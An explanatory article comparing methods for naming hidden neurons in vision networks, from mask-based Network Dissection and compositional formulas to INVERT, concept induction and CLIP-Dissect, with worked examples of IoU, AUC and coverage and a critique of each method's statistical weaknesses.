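# Labelling hidden neurons in vision models with human concepts, without segmentation masks

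## What it means to label a neuron, and why masks were needed

A neural network that recognises images passes each picture through layers of small computing units called neurons. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what each neuron responds to. Labelling a neuron means giving it a short name in ordinary words, such as "dog" or "box", that describes the images or parts of images on which its output is high. Researchers began automating this in 2017, using photographs in which people had marked the contents pixel by pixel. Many later methods were designed to work without this marking.

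### The basic terms

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) defines a neuron as a function from an image to a number. This number is the neuron's activation, and a high activation means a strong response. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, a neuron (some papers write "unit") is one channel of a layer. It first produces a grid of numbers, one for each location, called its activation map. If a neuron responds to dogs and the image shows a dog on a lawn, the cells over the dog have high values and those over the grass are near zero. The maps are coarse, often only 7 by 7 cells near the end of a network.

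Pooling turns the map into one number, usually the average. If one cell of a 7-by-7 map holds 9.8 and the other 48 hold zero, average pooling gives 0.2. Max pooling, which takes the largest value, gives 9.8. Both methods discard the position of the values in the map.

A concept is a property that a person can recognise and that an image or pixel either has or lacks, such as "dog", "striped" or "kitchen". A concept mask is a grid the size of the image with a 1 on every pixel that shows the concept and a 0 everywhere else. Labelling also requires a probing dataset (the images shown to the network) and usually a concept set (the list of allowed names). For a network that tells kitchens from bedrooms, the probing dataset might be 20,000 photographs of rooms and the concept set a list of 500 pieces of furniture, materials and colours. The photographs need not be the ones the network was trained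 on, because they serve only the analysis (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025, *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*).

A single label is not enough for some neurons. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes one that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated concepts, is called polysemantic. Labelling it a cat neuron would be partly correct but misleading, because the neuron also responds to the fronts of cars.

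One reason to label neurons is that networks pick up features nobody meant them to use. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a feature a shortcut if it helps a model do well on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images that differ systematically from them. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a model that relies on grass to recognise cows will fail on a cow at the beach. They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals. A neuron labelled "metal token" with a strong link to the output "pneumonia" would have been a warning. The label alone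 doesn't show that a feature is a shortcut, because that depends on the class. Grass, for example, is better evidence of a meadow than of a cow.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) treated each convolutional neuron as a program that outlines one kind of thing, and measured which kind it outlined best. This required labelled images, so Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into one, called Broden (for "broadly and densely labelled"). Objects, parts and materials in Broden have pixel-level outlines. Scene and texture labels cover the whole image, and a program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

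Broden has 1,197 concepts, according to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer paper from the same group. Coverage is uneven, with an average of 491 images per object label but only 38 per scene label.

The procedure for one neuron runs as follows.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and keep the neuron's activation maps.
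2. Gather the values from every location of every map, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of them exceed. Each neuron gets its own threshold, so neurons with small outputs and neurons with large ones compete on equal terms.
3. Stretch each map to the size of the concept masks by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels with weighted averages of the neighbouring cells. Pixels at or above the threshold count as active.
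4. Compare the active pixels with the mask of every concept in Broden. The best match becomes the label.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a neuron matches a concept. It is the number of pixels that are both active and inside the concept, divided by the number that are active, inside the concept, or both. If a neuron is active on 4 pixels of an image, the concept covers 6, and 3 pixels are in both, the union is 4 + 6 − 3 = 7 pixels and the IoU is 3/7, or about 0.43.

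Bau and colleagues do not compute this image by image. They add up the intersections over the dataset, add up the unions, and divide once:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

where M(x) is the set of active pixels in image x and L(x) the set of pixels that show the concept. Say a second image has 2 active pixels and 9 concept pixels, with 1 in common. Its union is 10. The two images together then score (3 + 1)/(7 + 10) = 0.24, and images in which the concept or the activation is large weigh more. The sums skip images with no labels of the concept's category, because an image that nobody annotated for materials is no evidence about "wood".

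A neuron counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if their IoU exceeds 0.04. This cut-off is a convention. Bau and colleagues report that moving it changes how many neurons qualify but not the ranking of the networks they compared. The cut-off is therefore adequate for comparing how many nameable neurons two networks have, but it is much weaker support for any particular neuron's label.

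The figure also looks very low, partly because of how IoU is calculated. The threshold leaves each neuron active on about 0.5% of the pixels, whatever it detects. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a neuron whose active pixels all lie inside the concept has an IoU of only 0.005/0.05, or 0.10. Even the neurons that Bau and colleagues display on the method's project page, for concepts such as houses, dogs and trains, score only about 0.09 to 0.29. An IoU therefore can't be read as a percentage of correctness, since 0.10 can be the highest possible score for a large concept but a poor score for a small one.

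Bau and colleagues tested whether people agreed with the automatic labels for neurons in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to recognise places. They showed raters 15 images per neuron, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They counted only neurons whose meaning people had agreed on. In the last convolutional layer, that was 194 of 256 neurons, and raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of phrases written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% compared with 82%, because Broden's colours and textures described only a minority of those neurons well.

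Earlier work had suggested that a random mixture of neurons is as easy to interpret as a single neuron, which raised doubts about whether single neurons should be labelled at all. To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the outputs of the 256 neurons in that last layer, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and the rest of the network can undo it exactly, so the network classifies as well as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In this network at least, single neurons matched human concepts better than random mixtures did, so it made sense to label them.

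### Labels with AND, OR and NOT

Network Dissection gives each neuron one concept, but neurons often respond to several. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, it labelled neuron 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, although the neuron also responds to pitches, tennis courts, volleyball courts and baseball fields. It labelled 15 of the 512 neurons in the same layer "pool table", which is unlikely to fully describe all 15.

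*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which reports both cases, keeps the masks, the 0.5% threshold and the IoU, but allows the label to be a formula. OR joins two masks, AND keeps their overlap, and NOT swaps ones and zeros. One formula in the paper is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and the small example above shows how such a formula can raise the IoU. Suppose the 6-pixel concept is "water", which shares 3 pixels with the neuron's 4. Suppose "river" covers 2 further pixels, including the neuron's remaining active pixel. Then "water OR river" covers 8 pixels and shares 4 with the neuron, for an IoU of 4/8, or 0.50. If 3 of the 8 pixels are blue and the neuron is active on none of those 3, adding "AND NOT blue" leaves 5 pixels, still shares 4, and raises the IoU to 4/5, or 0.80.

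Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts, which can form about 12 billion formulas of three concepts. That is too many to try, so they used beam search. It scores all single concepts, keeps the ten best, extends each of these with every concept and connective, keeps the ten best again, and repeats this up to a chosen formula length.

For neuron 106, the IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.12 with three concepts and to 0.17 with ten, and the ten-concept formula amounts to "sports field, but not a football field". The mean IoU over the whole layer rose 68%, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. This rise is less impressive than it sounds because a search that allows up to ten concepts also allows one, so an exhaustive search could never score lower with the higher limit. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn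 that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially.

Human readings of the formulas are better evidence. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 31% were polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as kinds of tower. Another 28 had a visual theme that was not apparent from the words. For example, the neuron labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detected vertical rails, which Broden has no name for. The last 10 detected narrower versions of a Broden concept, such as water that is not blue.

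That neuron for non-blue water was also one of the main contributors to the class "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, the prediction changed to "grotto". Three other networks trained on the same scene photographs made the same mistake, which suggests that the bias came from the photographs rather than from one network. The edit confirmed that the label had led them to a feature the model relied on too much.

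Beam search can discard a partial formula that would have led to the best one, and until 2025 nobody knew how often this happened. La Rosa and Gilpin then built a search that provably finds the best formula of a given length. On Broden, where concepts overlap, beam search had missed the best formula for 9% of the neurons they examined in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. Its scores were only slightly lower (for the affected ResNet-18 neurons, the mean IoU was 0.073 instead of 0.077), but the wording of the formula often differed enough to change how a reader would interpret the neuron.

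The other qualification is that the threshold keeps only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. La Rosa and colleagues sorted each neuron's activations into five ranges, from low to high, and labelled every range. About 85% of the neurons they inspected had unrelated concepts somewhere in their labels. They caution that such judgements are subjective. Even so, the gap between 31% and 85% is large, and a label based on the top 0.5% is best read as describing only the neuron's strongest responses.

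### What the masks cost

The most obvious objection to mask methods is that somebody has to outline every concept in every image, which is slow and expensive. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) lists this first among their limitations. The expense also keeps the list of concepts fixed. To find out whether a neuron in an X-ray model responds to metal tokens, one would first have to outline the tokens in many scans.

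A closed list of concepts does harm because the search always returns its best match, even when the right concept isn't on the list. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron for something absent from Broden would score badly. In the vertical rails example, the result was a string of odd words that only a person looking at the images could interpret. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for shortcut features, since a shortcut is quite likely to be something no annotator thought to mark. Mu and Andreas warn against taking the absence of a label as proof that the model ignores a concept.

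Mask methods also need a map of where in the image a neuron is active, to compare with the mask. A convolutional neuron has such a map, but a coordinate of a network's final output vector has only one number per image. The methods therefore apply mainly to convolutional neurons, as *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating neuron labels, notes. This excluded little in 2017, but it excludes a good deal more now that many vision models are transformers, which cut the image into patches and often summarise it in a single vector.

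Using masks also takes a lot of computation. To score one formula, a program has to combine and compare masks over every pixel of the dataset. A 200-by-200-pixel image takes 40,000 comparisons, while a yes-or-no label for the whole image would take one. In La Rosa and colleagues' tests, the original compositional search needed about an hour per neuron.

The most troubling weakness is that the procedure has no way to separate a weak match from a lucky one. Bykov and colleagues ran Network Dissection on a ResNet-18 and found a mean winning IoU of 0.058 in the last block of layers and 0.012 in the block before, which is well under the 0.04 cut-off. With over a thousand concepts to choose from, some concept will overlap a little with almost any pattern of activity, and the method doesn't test how much overlap chance would produce. La Rosa and colleagues ran their version on untrained networks,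 whose neurons cannot have learned any concept, and the search still returned labels, typically unions of colours such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". A spurious label such as "bakery shop" would be harder to recognise as meaningless than these unions.

Since 2020, researchers have tried four substitutes for hand-made masks. The first keeps human annotation but records only whether an image contains the concept, which requires no outlines and works for any neuron that outputs a number. The second replaces human annotation with an image-text model such as CLIP, which identifies the concepts in images by scoring how well a text fits each one. The third keeps the masks but generates them with a segmentation model, as Bau and colleagues did in 2020. The fourth uses a language model to generate the labels, so nobody has to list the concepts in advance.

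## Labelling neurons from whole-image labels

Labels that record only whether an image contains a concept exist in large quantities. ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, pairs each photograph with one of 1,000 class names. These labels don't show where the concept appears, so a method has to compare the neuron with the concept one whole image at a time, instead of comparing the neuron's activation map with a segmentation mask.

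### The neuron as a detector

Bykov and colleagues designed INVERT (short for "inverse recognition") to make this comparison. It first pools a convolutional neuron's activation map, normally by averaging, so that every neuron gives one number per image. INVERT then measures how well the neuron would detect each concept in the concept set and labels the neuron with the concept it detects best.

The problem is "inverse" because ordinary training starts with a concept and searches for a function that detects it, whereas labelling starts with a function, the neuron, and searches for the concept. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) starts from the same reversal to derive formal guarantees about when one can trust a neuron's label.

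INVERT's measure of detection is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve is a standard plot for judging detectors, but the number also has a plain meaning: it is the chance that the neuron is more active on a random image with the concept than on a random image without it. To compute it, one compares every image that has the concept with every image that lacks it:

AUC = Σ 1[f(x) < f(y)] / (n₀ × n₁)

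Here f is the neuron, x runs over the n₀ images without the concept, and y runs over the n₁ images with it. The term 1[f(x) < f(y)] equals 1 if the image with the concept has the higher activation, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 on three images with a dog, and 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 on three images without one. The 0.9 is higher than all three activations on the images without a dog, while the 0.7 and the 0.4 are each higher than two of them. The dog image has the higher activation in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 0.78.

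An AUC of 1 means that the neuron activates more strongly on every image with the concept than on any image without it, and an AUC of 0.5 is chance level. Because the score depends only on the order of the activations, the user does not have to choose an activation threshold. The score also uses the neuron's whole range of activations, whereas Network Dissection keeps only the top 0.5% of values.

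A high AUC can be misleading when the concept is rare. The ImageNet validation set, which Bykov and colleagues used for probing, has 50,000 photographs, 50 from each class. If a neuron has an AUC of 0.99 for one class, an image of that class ranks, on average, below about 500 of the 49,950 images from other classes, which is ten times as many images as the class contains. Someone looking through the neuron's most activating images might therefore see few from that class.

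### Narrow labels and broad ones

ImageNet's class names come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, so each class sits below more general words, as "beagle" sits below "dog" and "animal". Bykov and colleagues turned 473 of these general words (hypernyms) into extra concepts, each covering all the classes beneath it. Together with the 1,000 classes, they make 1,473 candidate concepts.

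Labels can also be formulas with AND, OR and NOT. INVERT finds them with the same kind of beam search as Mu and Andreas's method, but ranks them by AUC. The user sets the formula length L and the beam size B, the number of formulas the search keeps at each step. This search can also miss the best formula, although the error rates that La Rosa and Gilpin measured for IoU don't apply to AUC.

A third setting limits the concept fraction, which is the share of probing images for which the concept or formula is true:

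T(c) = (number of images with c) / (number of all images)

A single ImageNet class covers 50 of 50,000 images, a fraction of 0.001. The user can set a lower bound, α, on this fraction, and the search discards any label below it. An upper bound, one half by default, rules out near-universal labels such as "NOT goldfish".

The lower bound matters because AUC favours narrow labels. A formula that is true only of the image on which the neuron is most active has an AUC of exactly 1, because that image outranks all the others, but we learn almost nothing about the neuron from such a formula. AUC also favours narrow labels in less extreme cases. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.9 on one Siamese cat, 0.8 on five foxes, 0.7 on four other cats and 0.1 on the 90 remaining images. "Siamese cat" has an AUC of 1, although it leaves out most of the animals the neuron responds to. "Cat" has an AUC of only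 0.96, because the foxes rank above the four other cats.

Bykov and colleagues found this trade-off in all four ImageNet classifiers they tested (ResNet18, GoogleNet, EfficientNet-B0 and the transformer ViT-B/16). They randomly chose 50 neurons from the last layer before the output in each model, and varied α and the formula length. AUC was generally highest when the label was a single class and there was no lower bound on how many images it had to cover. Scores fell when labels had to cover at least 0.2%, 0.5% or 1% of the images, equivalent to two, five or ten classes. Longer formulas, with up to five concepts, recovered some of the loss.

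An INVERT label therefore depends partly on α. For one ResNet18 neuron, Bykov and colleagues show three different labels for three values of α, each broader and with a lower AUC than the last. None of the three is wrong, so anyone who reports such labels should give α and the AUC with them. It is also sensible to try a few values of α to see how far the label can widen before the AUC drops sharply.

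### Could the match be luck?

Unlike Network Dissection, INVERT has a test for whether a match is better than chance, because the AUC is a rescaled version of the Mann–Whitney U statistic. The Mann–Whitney test gives the probability (p-value) of an AUC at least this far from 0.5 if the neuron had nothing to do with the concept. Bykov and colleagues illustrate the test with a neuron in ViT-B/16. A deliberately poor label has a p-value of 0.35, so chance could easily explain the match, while the labels that INVERT found all have p-values below 0.005.

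The test is meant for one concept chosen in advance, but INVERT applies it to the concept that scored highest in a search. At the usual 0.05 level, 5% of unrelated concepts pass by chance. With 1,473 candidates, that is about 74 concepts, roughly half of them with an AUC above 0.5, and the search picks the highest. The paper describes no correction for this.

The missing correction matters more when a concept has few images. With 50 images of a class among 50,000, an AUC of about 0.58 is enough to pass at the 0.05 level. The strictest common correction divides 0.05 by the number of candidates, which raises the required AUC to about 0.67. A label with an AUC of 0.9 passes either way, so the correction will seldom change the result for ImageNet classes. But if each concept had only five images, the highest AUC among a thousand unrelated concepts would typically be nearly 0.9 by chance. The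 problem is worse for formulas, because there are far more of them and an AND can reduce a concept to a handful of images.

A cleaner procedure would choose the label on one set of images and test it once on another. Passing that test would still show only that the neuron and the concept are related, and a neuron that responds to wheels is also related to "car", "road" and "bicycle".

### Accuracy where the right label is known

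Nobody knows the correct label of a hidden neuron, but training assigns a class to each output neuron. Bykov and colleagues ran INVERT and Network Dissection on the output neurons of five models and counted how often each method recovered the right class.

| Model | Task and dataset | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN (ResNet50) | segmentation, MS COCO | 95.06% | 98.77% |
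| FCN (ResNet50) | segmentation, MS COCO | 95.24% | 95.24% |
| ResNet18 | classification, ImageNet | 19.2% | 73.2% |
| GoogleNet | classification, ImageNet | 19.7% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet161 | classification, ImageNet | 19.1% | 86.9% |

The comparison on the ImageNet models, where the gap is huge, was unfair to Network Dissection. The method requires masks, and Bykov and colleagues made them from ImageNet's bounding boxes, which are only rectangles around the objects. A more serious problem is that a classifier's output neuron gives one number per image, so it has no map to compare with a mask. The low scores confirm that Network Dissection is unsuitable for such neurons, but they are not evidence that it labels convolutional neurons badly.

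The two segmentation models make a better comparison because their outputs are maps. The methods perform similarly on these models. For Mask R-CNN, their scores correspond to 80 and 77 correct out of 81 outputs. INVERT did this without using the masks, which is the more useful result for anyone who has none.

Output neurons are also an easy case for INVERT. Training pushes each one to give its highest values to images of one class, which is almost exactly what AUC measures, and the correct label is always among the candidate concepts. Hidden neurons aren't trained to match a particular class, and the candidates may not include a concept that describes them.

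In another experiment, Bykov and colleagues used neurons from the last hidden layer to classify images from Caltech101, a different image collection. They took 46 Caltech classes that have a close equivalent in ImageNet. For each class, they found the neuron with the highest AUC for the ImageNet equivalent and connected that neuron directly to the Caltech class, without any training. These single neurons were right 40% to 63% of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 2% for guessing. Taking the minimum over several well-matched neurons, a numerical version of AND, raised accuracy to as much as 86% in EfficientNet-B4 but lowered it in AlexNet. An ordinary classification layer trained on the outputs of all the neurons in that hidden layer reached 92% to 98%.

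So a high AUC on one dataset does carry over to new photographs. However, the experiment starts from a concept and picks the best neuron out of hundreds or thousands. Labelling starts from a particular neuron, and even the best available concept may fit it poorly.

More recent methods score higher than INVERT on at least one benchmark. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) tested labels by generating pictures of each one and measuring the AUC between these pictures and control images. Over six combinations of model and training data, INVERT's labels averaged between 0.76 and 0.88. CLIP-Dissect, which replaces the annotators with an image-text model, scored between 0.74 and 0.90 and beat INVERT on three of the six. *LINE*'s own method, in which a language model keeps revising the label, scored between 0.93 and 0.97, but the test favours it because it also uses generated pictures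 to choose its labels. *LINE* also criticises AUC because it often saturates, meaning that several candidates score at or near the maximum and AUC is little help in choosing among them.

### Where AUC and IoU disagree

AUC and IoU don't pick the same labels, so AUC is not an easy substitute for masks. Bykov and colleagues ran both methods on networks trained to recognise places, using the same images from Broden, and scored each method's single-concept labels with both AUC and IoU.

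| Layer | INVERT: mean AUC | INVERT: mean IoU | Network Dissection: mean AUC | Network Dissection: mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, layer 4 | 0.90 | 0.006 | 0.84 | 0.058 |
| ResNet18, layer 3 | 0.88 | 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.012 |
| DenseNet161, features | 0.89 | 0.002 | 0.74 | 0.036 |
| DenseNet161, dense block 4 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.015 |

Each method does best on the score it maximises, so its results on the other scores are more informative. In layer 4 of ResNet18, Network Dissection's labels have an AUC of 0.84, so they also predict fairly well which images activate the neuron. In layer 3 their AUC is 0.55, barely above the chance level of 0.5. The very low IoUs in that layer were already a reason to doubt the labels, and this AUC makes it hard to trust them as descriptions of whole images.

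INVERT's labels do even worse on IoU, with values close to zero throughout. Across all concepts with a non-zero IoU, AUC and IoU are only weakly related, with average correlations between 0.21 and 0.36. Some of the high AUCs are also doubtful. When labels could contain two concepts, INVERT's mean AUC in layer 4 rose from 0.90 to 0.997, while the mean IoU fell to 0.002. The likely cause is formulas that hold for only a few images, which a lower bound on the concept fraction would have excluded.

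For example, one neuron in layer 3 of ResNet18 has its highest IoU with "car" and its highest AUC with "ocean". Ocean scenes are among the images with the highest average activation, yet the IoU for "ocean" is zero, so none of the neuron's above-threshold pixels fall on anything marked as ocean. Bykov and colleagues consider this a failure of IoU.

Another reading is that the neuron responds to both oceans and cars, and each score reflects one of these responses. Average pooling can give a higher score to a map that is moderately active everywhere than to one with a single strong peak. A map with 0.5 in all 49 cells averages 0.5, while a map with one cell at 9.8 and zeros elsewhere averages 0.2. An expanse of water could plausibly produce the first kind of map and a small car the second. If so, "ocean" describes the neuron's average and "car" describes its peaks, and max pooling might have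 changed INVERT's label. Which label is more relevant depends on how the network uses the map. ResNet18 averages the layer 4 maps before classifying, so the average matters there. The layer 3 maps pass in full to further convolutions, so their peaks may matter just as much.

A more basic problem with ignoring location is that two concepts that always occur in the same images have identical AUCs, and more data of that kind won't separate them. For example, if every probing image with a cow also has grass, and no other image has grass, a grass neuron gets the same score for "cow" as for "grass". A mask would distinguish the two, because the active pixels would lie on the ground. This limitation matters when looking for shortcut features, which are often backgrounds that accompany an object.

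The remedy is to add images that break the link, such as grass without cows and cows on sand. Whole-image labels make this easy. To merge two collections, Bykov and colleagues label each image "yes" or "no" for every concept in the other collection. Where the subjects don't overlap, as with flowers and celebrity faces, all of these labels can be set to "no". When they used this method to add images with Chinese watermarks to ImageNet, the label of one neuron changed from "African chameleon" to "Chinese text".

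### Concept induction

INVERT uses every image and returns the concept with the best ranking. Pascal Hitzler and colleagues at Kansas State University use only the images at the two extremes of activation, and look for a description that is true of one group and false of the other. They do this with concept induction, a technique from formal logic that takes a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples, and a knowledge base K of facts and general rules. It returns a description E such that E(p) follows from K for every p in P, and E(n) does not follow from K for any n in N. If no description separates the sets perfectly, it returns the best approximations.

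In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) applied this to a ResNet50V2 they had trained to tell apart ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, highways and skyscrapers. They took the images from ADE20K, which includes detailed outlines of objects, but used only the list of objects in each image. They linked these objects to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia, which serves the same purpose as INVERT's hypernyms. If some positive images contain sofas and others armchairs, the program can move up to a class that covers both. A class can describe an image only if it, or something below it, matches the name of an annotated object, so fewer than 2 million classes are usable in practice.

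The 2023 version of the study, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues), works through an example from the last hidden layer. Neuron 1 has a maximum activation of 10.90 over 1,370 images. Images at or above 80% of this (8.72) form the set P, and images at or below 20% (2.18) form the set N. The program ignores images in between. The best description was "cross_walk", with a score of 0.994.

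That score is the coverage:

coverage(E) = (|Z₁| + |Z₂|) / |P ∪ N|

where Z₁ is the set of positive images that fit the description and Z₂ the set of negative images that don't. In other words, it is the share of images that the description sorts correctly, and it has a serious defect when N is much larger than P. With 5 positive and 995 negative images, a description that fits no image at all has a coverage of 0.995. The results bear this out. Every active neuron got a label with a coverage above 0.96, including labels that then failed completely. "Paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, and not one of the 87 new images found under that name activated the neuron. AUC doesn't have this defect, because a label that fits no image wins no pairs.

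The cut-offs are also arbitrary, as Dalal and colleagues acknowledge. In their first attempt, *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023), Dalal, Sarker and colleagues tried three ways of dividing the images, with cut-offs at half the maximum or at zero.

### Testing the induced labels

Unlike INVERT, concept induction tests its labels on new images. For each label, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for the label's words and ran up to about 200 results through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of a first batch activated the neuron. They then used the remaining images in a Mann–Whitney test of whether the neuron responds more strongly to its own label's images than to those of other labels. Neither batch was used to choose the label, so the best-of-many problem doesn't arise in the same form.

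Of the 64 neurons, 14 were never active. The test confirmed labels for 20 of the remaining 50, and 19 of these 20 passed the Mann–Whitney test, all except "building". Two of the 19 neurons share the label "skyscraper", which leaves 18 different labels. Of the 186 crosswalk images, 165 (89%) activated neuron 1, compared with 29% of the images for other labels.

The tables define "activated" as reaching 80% of the neuron's maximum, a threshold of 8.72 for neuron 1. In the second batch, 43 of 47 crosswalk images supposedly reached it, yet the mean activation over all 47 was 4.17. Both can't be true, since 43 such images alone would bring the mean to about 8. A follow-up paper, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), resolves the contradiction by listing the same percentages under "above zero". A confirmed label therefore means only that the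 neuron gives some response to at least 80% of the label's images.

The threshold is low enough for some very unspecific neurons to pass. The "road" neuron responds to all road images, but also to 74% of the others. The neuron for "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a highway, responds to 96% of images that show one and 85% of those that don't. These false-positive rates are probably overestimates, because the "other" images came from searches for things like crosswalks and fire hydrants, and many of them show roads. When Dalal and colleagues switched to ADE20K images with extra annotations from paid workers, the rate for "central reservation" fell from 85% to 45%, which is still high for a neuron that is supposed to indicate one thing.

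Two adjustments reduce responses to images from other searches. One is to require a stronger response. The "central reservation" neuron exceeds 60% of its maximum on only 3% of the other Google images. The other is to combine neurons. A single "skyscraper" neuron responds to 55% of images from other searches, while three skyscraper-related neurons are active together on 29% of them and still respond together to 95% of the skyscraper images.

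Dalal and colleagues tested two competing methods the same way. CLIP-Dissect, choosing from 20,000 common English words, produced labels that passed the 80% threshold for 8 neurons. GPT-4, given the lists of objects in the positive and negative images, did so for 27.

| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Different labels among them | 19 | 5 | 14 |
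| Neurons that also pass the Mann–Whitney test | 19 | 8 | 25 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best. It produced the most varied labels, but GPT-4 labelled the most neurons. Many of GPT-4's labels, such as "Bathroom" and "Living Room", are scene classes the network was trained to output, which are safe guesses for neurons one step before the output. CLIP-Dissect did poorly, but it worked without the human annotations that the other two relied on. A second evaluation measured how well a classifier could recognise each concept from all 64 neurons together, and concept induction and CLIP-Dissect both reached about 92% accuracy. Because this evaluation tests the layer as a whole, it gives little evidence about whether any one neuron has the right label.

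The method has since worked with another network (InceptionV3) and another scene collection (SUN2012), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026). The study confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, 29 of which passed the Mann–Whitney test. Six of the 32 have the label "snowy mountain", which is nearly the name of an output class. Another has the label "broccoli, cheese". It passed comfortably, responding to 94% of the images for its own label and 39% of the others, but a network that sorts scenes is unlikely to have a neuron for broccoli with cheese. The neuron may well respond to food in general. The test can show that a label fits new images, but it can't rule out that a broader label would fit better.

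Object lists also limit what a label can describe, since a neuron may respond to a texture or an edge that no annotator would list. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) replaces the objects with measurements. It takes small patches, mostly background, from photographs of crops and weeds, and computes 338 numerical properties of each patch, such as edge strength and coarseness. Each label is then a range of values, such as high edge strength. This requires no human annotation, but a range of values for a texture filter is much harder to understand than an object label like "crosswalk".

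This study also used a stricter test than the earlier ones. It kept 30% of the images out of the label search and required a minimum effect size as well as statistical significance. The effect size, Cliff's delta, equals twice the AUC minus 1 if there are no ties, so the minimum of 0.33 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.67. Of 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a family of measurements, 22,332 were significant, but only 13,164 (27% of all pairs) also had a large enough effect. Testing for significance alone would have accepted about 9,000 matches too weak to be of use, which is a good reason to report every label's AUC as well as its p-value.

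Labels of this kind passed most often in the middle layers of the networks, where 40% of the pairs passed on average, compared with 12% in the deep layers. This is consistent with the usual view that neurons respond more to textures in earlier layers and more to objects in deeper ones. Dalal and colleagues also compared the pass rates with how well the same classifiers could guess the class from background patches alone, and found that the two did not rise together. Sugarcane images, with moderate reliance on background, had the highest pass rate (40.5%), and cassava images, with high reliance, had the lowest (19.2%). The number of neurons with a background label is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on the background.

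## Labelling neurons from unlabelled images with an image-text model

Whole-image labels take less work to produce than segmentation masks, but people still have to write them, and a neuron can only get a name that the annotators used. An image-text model scores how well any text fits any image, so the images need no annotation and the list of possible names can be as long as a dictionary.

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how it was trained on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own text's vector, and away from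 those of other texts in the same batch. Images and texts therefore share one space, where a photograph of a beagle lies closer to the word "beagle" than to the word "teapot". CLIP can then sort photographs into categories not used in its training, by encoding the category names and picking the closest name for each photograph.

### The three steps of CLIP-Dissect

CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2022, uses these scores in place of human annotation. It needs the network under study, a set of probing images and a list of concepts.

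1. Encode every probing image and every concept with CLIP, and multiply the vectors together. This gives a matrix with one row per image and one column per concept, in which each entry is CLIP's score for how well that concept fits that image.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record the neuron's activation on each. For a convolutional neuron, this is the average of the activation map.
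3. Compare the neuron's activations with each column of the matrix. The concept with the most similar column becomes the label.

The two models only need to process the same images, so the method works for any neuron that gives one number per image, including those in transformers. The matrix is the same for every neuron and has to be computed only once. Labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 took under four minutes. Users can add a concept by adding a line to a text file. Oikarinen and Weng normally use the 20,000 most common English words as concepts.

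### Choosing the most similar concept

The choice of similarity measure in the last step greatly affects how many neurons get the right name. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, here the neuron's activations and a concept's column. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the concept set, it gave the right name for only 15.9% of the output neurons of a ResNet-50, while SoftWPMI, which Oikarinen and Weng developed, gave the right name for 95.0%.

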